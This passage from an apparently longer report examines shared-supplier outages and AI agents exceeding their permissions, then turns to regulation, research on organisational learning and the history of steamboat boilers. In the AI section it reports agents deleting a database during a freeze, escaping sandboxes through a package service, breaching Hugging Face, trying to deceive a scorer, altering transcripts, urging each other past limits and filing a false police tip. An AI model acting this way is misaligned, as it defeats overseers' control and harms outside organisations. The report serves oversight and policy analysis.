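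These changes go well beyond fixing the two original bugs. However, the company is assessing its own work, and "in most cases" leaves an unknown number of exceptions. One later incident is mildly encouraging. On 26 November 2026, a fault kept some customers out of Cloudflare's control panel, but website traffic kept flowing, according to Albeu's *Cloudflare rikthen funksionimin e panelit të administrimit përpara Black Friday*. In the outage a year earlier, the control panel and the traffic had failed together.

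### How reliable suppliers create shared failures

In a common-mode failure, a single cause makes several things fail together. This can happen even if every customer has chosen sensibly. In a region with 100 hospitals, for example, each hospital could use its own supplier, which is down one day in 1,000, or a better supplier that they all share, which is down one day in 10,000.

| | Separate suppliers | One shared supplier |
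| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital-days lost in a year, on average | 36.5 | 3.65 |
| Chance that ten or more hospitals are down on a given day | Less than 1 in a quadrillion | 1 in 10,000 |
| Hospitals down when the shared supplier fails | – | 100 |

Each hospital that switches to the shared supplier cuts its own risk by 90%, and the region loses far fewer hospital-days. But while a hospital in trouble can send patients to neighbours that use other suppliers, if they all share one, there will be a day about once every 27 years when none of them can help. No hospital has a reason to consider that danger when choosing a supplier, because its own choice barely changes it. Companies that build on a few AI model providers face the same problem.

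CrowdStrike's update disrupted services worldwide even though it affected less than 1% of Windows machines, because a good supplier attracts customers who have a lot to lose. In November 2025, the social network X, OpenAI and Spotify had trouble on the same day because they all used Cloudflare. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), which measured the outage from outside, found that a significant share of the Cloudflare-dependent services it monitored were returning errors within minutes.

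Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025) quotes advice to use several providers for the system that directs visitors to a website, and to divide applications so that one provider's failure does not take everything offline. But a second supplier helps only if it can take over the first one's work. A company that stores its data with one supplier and filters its traffic through another has two ways to fail. A service that needed Amazon's cloud service, Microsoft's and Cloudflare would have failed three times between 20 October and 18 November 2025, when all three had major outages (João, 2026, *The Internet Brief #2*).

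The customer must also be able to switch during an outage. On 18 November some of Cloudflare's customers could not redirect their traffic because logging in depended on the system that had failed. FirstEnergy's standby server had a similar weakness in 2003, when it received the same stalled program as the main one. Keeping a second supplier ready costs money every month, and a small business may reasonably accept a few hours of downtime instead. The case for a second supplier is much stronger for a hospital or an emergency service.

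### Microsoft, the courts and the regulators

Microsoft changed its requirements for security companies faster than any regulator did. In September 2024 it met security companies and US officials, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Boosts Device Security With Windows Resiliency Initiative*. Two months later, Microsoft (2024) announced a way to remotely repair computers that cannot start, along with safer update practices for the companies in its antivirus programme. Under these practices, updates "must be gradual" and companies must monitor them for harm, according to SecurityWeek.

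Microsoft announced the requirement four months after the crash. It is a condition of partnership with the company and has no legal force. Microsoft also sells competing security products, so its rivals have some reason to be wary of rules it writes.

The requirement limits how far a bad update can spread, while moving security software out of the kernel would make each failure less serious. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) promised selected partners a private preview of the tools needed for the move, starting in July 2025. An expert quoted by Channel Dive thinks the 2024 failure would probably have been much less severe if CrowdStrike's software had run outside the kernel. CrowdStrike agreed to work towards the move but warned that Windows could not yet support a robust security product without any kernel driver.

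Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, puts the damage from the CrowdStrike failure in the billions of dollars. How much of that CrowdStrike will have to pay depends partly on its contracts. Software contracts commonly limit what a supplier owes, but the limits often do not apply to gross negligence. Delta Air Lines, which put its losses at about $500 million, sued CrowdStrike in October 2024, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge let its gross negligence claim proceed. A victory for Delta would give suppliers a stronger financial reason to stage their updates.

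The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, treats dependence on shared technology suppliers as a risk to the financial system. Financial supervisors can inspect suppliers they designate as critical and recommend changes, but they cannot directly order a supplier to stage its updates. Supervisors named the first 19 critical suppliers on 18 November 2025, the day of Cloudflare's first outage. The list included Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses but neither Cloudflare nor CrowdStrike.

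Britain's rules for critical suppliers to finance took effect on 1 January 2025, but they apply only to companies that the Treasury designates, and a year later it had designated none. In November 2025 the government introduced a wider bill that would let regulators designate critical suppliers to services such as energy, transport and health. Parliament and the EU both passed their financial laws before the CrowdStrike failure, so neither was a response to it.

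An outage in November 2026 showed why rules for finance alone are too narrow. Microsoft's business email failed for more than 12 hours, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026). Some trading firms reported delays, but British police forces also lost online crime reports, and pharmacists warned that prescriptions might be late. Staging updates would not prevent every outage of this kind. The same article lists major cloud failures in 2026 that began with cooling faults, power cuts and drone strikes. Customers need a working alternative when such failures happen.

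The pressure to skip the stages is also growing. João reports that researchers and AI tools are finding software flaws faster, and that companies patching in a hurry have caused some of the recent outages. Cloudflare's second outage, on 5 December, happened during such a repair. But even an urgent change can go through a short first stage. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident three minutes after the change. If Cloudflare had limited the change to a small share of its servers for even ten minutes and monitored them separately, it would probably have caught the fault there.

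## AI agents that exceeded their permissions, 2025–2026

In July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies. Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-English instructions. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

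The agent could write to the live database because Replit did not then separate it from the development database. The software did not enforce the freeze, which existed only as text in the conversation. Lemkin was the only person supervising the agent, and he learned about the deletion afterwards. The agent told him the data could not be recovered, but he restored it.

Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating development and live databases automatically. There was no independent investigation, so this account relies on public statements by Lemkin and Replit. The separation was a good fix because it holds whatever the agent does, much as the Therac-20's circuits kept the beam off whatever the software did.

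An agent works out its own steps, so its operator cannot list in advance what might go wrong, whereas CrowdStrike's faulty file did the same thing on every machine. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) cites a Salt Security survey in which nearly half of the security and technology professionals had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an agent in the past year. The true share is probably lower, because Salt sells protection against such actions and the figure includes suspected cases.

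### The breach of Hugging Face

The most serious known case occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and left off the safeguards that it applies to its products to measure the models' full ability.

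The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. They could install software packages from a service inside OpenAI's network, and they used this service to exchange messages and reach the internet. Most of the damage came from agents running an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Other agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR released its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

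METR studied the agents' behavior. OpenAI's response was outside the scope of that study, so the evidence about which staff knew what, and when, comes only from OpenAI. The times below are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 April | Write a first stray file to the package service | |
| 12 May | Leave a first message there for other agents | |
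| 26 May | Reach the internet through the service | Around this time, an internal team sees the messages and some of the internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gain administrator access to the service | An alert leads on-call staff to the ExploitGym run; they advise that stopping it is not required |
| 4–6 July | Overload the service until it fails | Responders find the break-in, rebuild the service and close the known route |
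| 7–8 July | Regain internet access and set up a new message board | OpenAI has resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Break into Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face discloses an attack; OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | Gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert at 12:03; staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
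| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, then says so publicly |
| 26 August | | OpenAI and METR publish full accounts |

The two companies' documents are inconsistent on a few dates. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the rebuilding of the package service under 8 July, but the log in the technical report shows it back online early on 6 July. The report's narrative begins on 8 May, although its log records the stray file of 20 April. METR's main text gives 8 July as the start of the tests, while its footnote and OpenAI both give 7 July. The table uses the more detailed record in each case.

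OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was responsible for the attack. While investigating the alert of 19 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference for this account.

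### Scale and damage

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, or about nine a minute. Around 700 took part in the attack. No human supervisor could have followed the messages as they were sent. METR's investigators had to use AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

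The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and took credentials for its messaging system, its cloud accounts and its internal network. In under 13 hours, they went from having access to one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters. They also used accounts or applications belonging to customers of other companies.

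The lasting harm seems to have been modest. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, and describes the internal data that the agents reached at Hugging Face as limited. An agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but the change never became part of the product. Someone intending damage could have done far more with the same access. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously while it worked out what it could do.

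### Impossible tasks

Some of the agents had been set tasks that nobody could complete. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and a number of these were probably faulty, because the weakness that the agent was supposed to exploit could not be exploited. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board:

(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

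Tasks that no model had solved were about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as tasks that at least one model had solved. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent, and agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join in.

OpenAI's technical report says the agents were looking for solutions online, but METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because the agents had worked out the expected answers within hours of setting up the board. Their written reasoning shows they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained improperly, so they looked for a way to deceive it. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, and the attack on Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores.

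Removing the broken tasks, or giving agents credit for reporting that a task cannot be done, would have taken away much of the incentive. Hiding the answers more carefully would have done little to stop agents that already had them.

In their reasoning, some of the agents also identified the attack as outside their task. One wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and continued. In another case, an agent paused for similar reasons, and a second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An instruction to stay within limits, such as Lemkin's freeze, is weak protection if an agent can recognise the limit and still cross it.

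### An alert on 27 June

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signs that the company missed or did not act on. The clearest was an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. The staff who investigated it correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board, but they advised that stopping the run was not necessary.

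OpenAI does not explain the reasoning. One likely reason is that staff expect alarms during a test of hacking ability, because the test looks like real hacking on a security monitor. Therac-25 operators became used to treatment pauses for a similar reason.

By the definition used for the other cases, OpenAI detected the failure by 27 June if the on-call staff had the authority to halt the run. The internal team that saw the messages in late May noticed earlier, but it is unclear whether that team could stop anything. If neither group counts, detection came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first extracted Hugging Face's credentials and nearly six days after the attack ended. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening, so nobody there ended it. It died down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons that METR could not establish.

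On 5 July the security team treated the break-in as a software flaw, closed the route the agents had used and told the supplier. These steps were sensible but narrow. The leaders of the response did not know what the internal team had seen in May or understand why the messages mattered. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and shortly after midnight the agents reached the internet again by another route.

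The early incidents also helped produce the later one, whereas a precursor usually leaves the machine unchanged. OpenAI was training the research model while the first message board existed, and automatic graders sometimes rewarded agents that cheated or tampered with their surroundings. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of probing became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the model, and that improper exchanges between agents became more serious. Letting a fault continue during training can therefore strengthen the behavior that causes the next fault.

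On 19 July, staff took five hours and 34 minutes after the alert to begin stopping the tests. In that time, the agents read 956 passwords and other secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems and gained control of a research cluster. OpenAI had no tool for halting every run of a given test at once, and has since started building one.

### Monitoring and the authority to stop

OpenAI has extended a system in which AI monitors read the agents' reasoning and actions. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something, and to page them at any hour for the most serious alerts. If the people paged cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

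The second rule is probably the more valuable, because it reverses the burden of proof the *Challenger* engineers faced. Staff who want to continue now have to show that the alarm is false. If staff had followed this rule on 19 July, they would have paused the tests by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets. On 27 June, following it would have stopped the run, because that alarm was real.

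OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, though the company already knew what to look for when it made the claim. An earlier alert would also have achieved nothing if staff had responded as they did in June.

The agents tried to falsify their own records, which the monitors rely on. METR found that the agents had made small alterations to about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both claims may be true if they refer to different records, but only OpenAI can check whether they do.

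OpenAI also says that its commercial products have protections that the test lacked. In its preliminary experiments, the tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 under product settings. That is reassuring for customers, but testing remains a problem because a developer has to switch those protections off at some point to learn how dangerous a model is, and the sandbox must then contain the model without them.

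### Similar incidents

OpenAI's review of past activity found many smaller cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's public list had 19 cases by mid-October, the earliest from January. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first refused it access. Another paid for something from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

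The automatic grader in the hospital case marked some of the resulting answers as correct. In a different kind of grading failure on 6 October, an OpenAI model acting as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports on its findings.

Some incidents became public only because outsiders noticed them. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Later that month, OpenAI reported that agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. In the case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, they reposted public information elsewhere. Transluce, an independent evaluator, said that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site, but OpenAI had not confirmed this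 (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists two similar incidents involving other developers, with nearly identical causes. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations because an outside company's test environment had been mistakenly connected to the internet. In May, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies from a badly configured sandbox.

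These failures were simpler than OpenAI's because the agents used access that nobody had blocked. A quick check before each run, such as trying to reach a real website from inside the sandbox, would probably have caught both. Developers also share outside testers. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, for instance, reports OpenAI's statement that incidents involving the security company Irregular and Britain's AI Security Institute were separate from the Hugging Face attack. If several developers rely on one tester's environment, a single wrong setting can expose all of them, just as a fault at Cloudflare affects otherwise unrelated sites.

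On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure, in which its agents already had ordinary access to the web and did not need to break out of a closed environment. They had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, submitted a federal form against instructions, and used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. These actions harmed public offices that had no part in the test.

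A test that October repeated some of the conditions behind the July attack. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language article on andreyex.ru, reports that Trajectory Labs, a research company, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. They were to obtain official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist. About 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark. Epoch noticed, and counted 36,411 requests in three hours to a decoy it had set up. Trajectory said that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch could not confirm. Anyone who had read the July reports could have foreseen much of this. The researchers did set out to study how agents behave when a task has no solution, but letting them do it on another organisation's website was an avoidable mistake.

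Companies are slow to report such events. Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, has collected 59 public cases from July 2025 to September 2026. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause. The measured delay depends on which event starts the count. OpenAI disclosed its case ten days after its agents entered Hugging Face, but 70 days after the first message on the board.

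The list also leaves out incidents that nobody has noticed or made public, so it cannot show how common such incidents are. A rising count may partly reflect better monitoring. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has its own list of 44 incidents and wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data. With that access, they could check explanations like the one OpenAI gave for an incident it disclosed on 18 November, in which an agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that OpenAI suspected a side effect of training meant to make models resist malicious instructions, but was "uncertain".

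### Two pauses and a shelved release

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code. In August it announced that it had also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks on models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. The incident was only part of the reason, as early tests had also suggested that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's own safety rules.

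The new controls soon failed. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which is probably a misprint for 20 September, because The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October. The incident became public on 25 September, a few hours after the disclosure about government websites.

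During the second pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before resuming training. It now trains and evaluates its most advanced models in offline environments, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Removing internet access is a stronger measure than policing it, and resembles the independent protection that regulators eventually demanded for the Therac-25.

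The pause was therefore more than a gesture, but OpenAI alone decided when to end it, and announced the restart 22 days later. The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says they had found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

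In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Such a delay is better evidence of caution than a statement of principle, because it costs the developer money and helps its rivals, but the developer can easily reverse it.

### Promises and laws

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The METR and Redwood review suggests what such evaluators can find. They would be less dependent on the company than the Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX, since they work for someone else, but the company would still control their access and could withdraw it.

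On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Days earlier Trump had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

| Measure | In force | Who can enforce it |
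| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's pauses | July to August, and 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI |
| Embedded evaluators | Promised in September 2026 | The companies themselves |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Nobody |
| California's frontier AI law | 1 January 2026 | The state's attorney general |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | The European Commission |
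| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The state's attorney general |

Legislators passed all three laws before the Hugging Face breach. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which was already in force, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The framework has to cover the risk that a model used inside the company will get round the company's oversight, which is close to what happened in the breach. But the developer decides what the framework contains, just as Knight Capital decided what counted as reasonable controls.

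The California law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face attack caused neither. Deception also counts if a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents' tampering with their transcripts might qualify because ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception, but this is arguable. New York's act will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours for the incidents it covers.

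The EU's powers are the strongest. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's first disclosure. It can demand documents, test models, order developers to restrict or withdraw them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

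However, the act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype, so OpenAI could argue that the exemption covers it. The Commission could reply that the test became a real-world one when it reached 41 of another company's servers. It could also rely on the part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale. The drafters seem to have assumed that a model becomes dangerous to outsiders when its developer releases it.

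## How industries learn from failure: evidence beyond these cases

The eight cases were chosen because they failed, so they cannot show how often fast adoption ends badly. The same eight failures could have come from eighty risky deployments or eighty thousand. The cases also cannot show that better governance would have prevented the failures, because they include no well-governed organisations for comparison.

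Suppose 90% of fast automated systems have no reliable way to be stopped, and that this makes no difference to their safety. The chance that eight randomly chosen failures would all involve such systems is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so finding the weakness in every case would be little evidence that it contributes to failure. If only half of systems had the weakness, the chance would be 0.4%, and the same finding would be strong evidence. Nobody knows the true proportion. The problem is worse for the eight cases in this report, because they were included only if their controls were missing, untested or voluntary, so the pattern was bound to appear.

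Part of the answer comes from industries that have for decades also recorded the organisations and years in which nothing went wrong.

### What airlines, railways and rocket launches show

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 310 US airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and lesser incidents between 1983 and 1997. They asked whether an airline learns more from failures with varied causes or from failures that resemble one another. Using the reports of US accident investigators, they sorted the causes into 23 types and calculated a diversity score:

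diversity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of causes that belong to type i. An accident with one cause scores 0, and one with four different causes scores 1.39. The researchers compared each airline's score over the previous three years with its current rate of accidents and incidents. They allowed for the airline's size, age and profits, the number and severity of its earlier failures, and the experience of the whole industry.

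Airlines whose past failures had more varied causes went on to have fewer failures. The average rate was 4.07 failures per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within each event was associated with a rate 0.88 lower, and the same increase in variety across an airline's events with a rate 1.66 lower. The number of past failures mattered much less, since by the study's estimates an increase of one standard deviation in that number was associated with a rate only about 0.2 lower.

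An airline executive gave the researchers an example of how variety might help. His airline had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane, and in the other, a maintenance crew forgot to replace some engine covers. If both had been pilot errors, the airline might simply have retrained its pilots. Because the two accidents had nothing obvious in common, the airline looked further and found that pressure to leave on time had contributed to both.

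Past errors of a given type reduced later errors of the same type only among accidents with a single cause. This suggests that a narrow fix can work for a simple accident but does little to prevent complicated ones, like most of the eight cases.

The benefit of variety also appeared mainly in airlines that flew few types of aircraft. Airlines with mixed fleets improved as the industry gained experience, however varied their own accidents were. Some of the effect may come from the investigations, because more thorough ones record more causes.

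*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* makes a more general objection to this kind of research, showing that a common method can find learning where there is none. The method, used in many studies, predicts the next outcome from running totals of past successes and past failures. The attempts after an organisation's third failure, up to and including its fourth, are by definition a run of successes that ends in a failure. Within every such run, the failure comes when the count of successes is at its highest. The calculation therefore makes successes appear to raise the chance of failure and, to compensate, makes past failures appear to lower it, which can be mistaken for learning.

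In a simulation of 1,000 attempts, each with the same 1% chance of failing, a test designed to give false positives 5% of the time gave them about half the time or more. When the researchers applied a better method to liver transplants, they found little evidence that surgical teams learned from failed operations. In some versions of the analysis, one failure made another slightly more likely.

The paper lists the airline study among those with a similar design. The result about variety is less exposed than most because it uses only the previous three years, not a running total. But airlines with more accidents also tended to have more varied ones (the correlation between the number and variety of events was 0.82), so the two effects are hard to separate. The effect of variety is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

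The objection applies more directly to the best-known finding about large failures. In *Failing to Learn?*, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) used these running totals to study organisations that launch rockets into orbit. They concluded that organisations learn more from failures than from successes and retain the lessons for longer, and that the size of a failure affects how much they learn. In a press release, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), the University of Colorado Denver went further, claiming that organisations that fail spectacularly often do better in the long run.

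An organisation loses less by learning from a small failure than from a large one, but it can easily count the small failure as a success. The space shuttle is a plausible example. In October 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of *Atlantis* and hit one of its boosters. The mission succeeded, and NASA kept flying. Foam also struck *Columbia* when it took off in January 2003, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return. This time investigators reviewed 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

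In the airline data, however, carriers with more severe past accidents had higher accident rates afterwards, probably because poor safety caused both. A disaster forces an organisation to pay attention, but there is no good evidence that it reliably makes the organisation safer.

Organisations can also learn from others' failures. Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin's 2007 study of US freight railways compared each company's accident costs with its own experience and that of other railways. Railways learned mostly from their own experience when their accident record was close to what they expected, and more from others when it was much better or worse. If this is right, a company with an ordinary safety record is the least likely to study a competitor's accident, even though it may have the same weakness. This study also used running totals, so the finding is suggestive rather than established.

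The rate at which lessons fade is the least certain finding. Haunschild and Sullivan tried a few ways of weighting past accidents, and another might fit better. The best of them gave full weight to accidents from the previous year, two-thirds to those from the year before, one-third to those from the year before that, and none to older ones. In 2015 Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler described a cycle of learning and forgetting, in which a serious error draws an organisation's attention to safety, then attention drifts back to goals such as efficiency until the next error. If lessons do fade within a few years, fixes that depend on people remembering the accident will weaken too, while an interlock or automatic limit will keep working.

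### Steamboat boilers, 1816–1860

American steamboats went from their first disasters to an effective law, a full cycle that none of these studies covers. The records are good enough to measure the risk at each stage. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that 3,270 people died in steamboat boiler explosions between 1816 and 1848.

Most explosions happened at or near docks. The pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat stopped, but the crew kept the fire burning to save time on departure. The water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. Engineers had noticed that low water was dangerous but did not know why. One popular theory was that the water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which blew up.

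In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate, in what was probably the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836, a team under the physicist Alexander Dallas Bache ran experiments and blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure. The institute published the report in its own journal but printed only 500 separate copies, and few people on the rivers read it.

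Congress passed its first safety law in July 1838, three months after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. It required an inspection of each boiler every six months but set no standard for the inspectors to apply. Mashaw (2008), a legal historian, reports that the boat's owner paid the inspector five dollars, and because boats travelled long distances, captains could choose the most lenient inspector along the route. The law also made an explosion evidence of negligence and allowed prosecutors to charge careless crew with manslaughter, but juries would not convict people for simple carelessness. In ten years prosecutors brought 18 cases and won nine, and the authorities later remitted some or all of the penalty in six of those.

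Some of the law's technical rules may have done harm. One required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, which could apparently set off an explosion under some conditions. Another required metal rods or chains in the steering gear, which made boats so hard to steer that Congress repealed the rule in 1843.

The law of August 1852 put inspectors on a government salary and barred an inspector in one district from relaxing a repair order from another. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots, who risked losing their licences if they failed to report a known defect. Nine supervising inspectors met every year to write rules, and they collected information for Congress. By the measure used for the other cases, the first binding rule took about 22 years and the first effective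 one about 36, counting from 1816.

The table covers the Mississippi and its tributaries. Its figures come from the estimates of explosions, deaths and travel in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), added up for each period.

| | 1831–1838 | 1839–1852 | 1853–1860 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law in force | None until July 1838 | The weak law | The strong law |
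| Explosions | 63 | 151 | 47 |
| Deaths | 735 | 1,557 | 578 |
| Deaths per year | 92 | 111 | 72 |
| Deaths per billion person-miles | 246 | 92 | 28 |

Under the weak law, the risk of a given journey fell by more than 60%, but deaths per year rose by a fifth because people were travelling so much more. Newspapers reported the deaths, but nobody at the time could calculate the risk. In 1840 steamboat owners complained to Congress that it was regulating them although their boats were constantly getting safer. These figures support their claim about safety, although they had a commercial reason to make it.

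Historians disagree about how much the second law achieved. John Burke argued in 1966 that leaving safety to the owners had failed, and that public pressure and scientific knowledge eventually produced a law that worked. Langlois and his colleagues reply that boats had been getting safer from the start, as craftsmen improved boilers, pumps and gauges. They found that the 1838 law had no measurable effect, but that explosions fell sharply after 1852, beyond the existing trend. Their estimates of how many explosions there would have been if the trend had continued add up to about 131 between 1853 and 1860, compared with the 47 that occurred. At the usual 12 deaths per explosion, the law may have saved about 1,000 lives in eight years.

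That number is probably too high. Better water gauges and a new pump that kept working at the dock came into wide use shortly before the law, so they may explain some of the drop. The gap also narrowed. The expected rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but less than twice the actual rate by 1860. The law may have brought forward some improvements that would have come anyway, which would still have saved many lives in the meantime.

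Langlois and colleagues suggest in closing that federal research may have mattered more than federal rules, but their results give this little support. In 1849 the Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from the Franklin Institute's work, but the researchers found no significant break in the trend at 1850. Knowledge may spread too gradually to cause a sharp break. The effects of research and regulation are also hard to separate, because the stronger law turned much of what the experts had learned into requirements.

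Enforcement was uneven at first. In Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, a supporter claimed that the Mississippi system had lost no passengers in the law's first seven months. Yet the magazine complained in *Steamboat Inspectors* that inspectors in its own district were too easy on owners and that most boats there did not meet the requirements. According to *Steamboat-Inspection Service* (Short, 1922), the inspectors reported by 1862 that the owners' early hostility had given way to general approval. The inspectors were praising their own work, but some western owners had wanted a government inspection service from the beginning, partly because the government would pay for it.

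The figures stop in 1860. In April 1865 the boilers of the badly overcrowded *Sultana* exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,000 people, well above the total for the previous eight years in the table. One such disaster can outweigh years of improvement, so a short run of good years is weak evidence that a safety rule has worked.

### Automatic landing: proof before use

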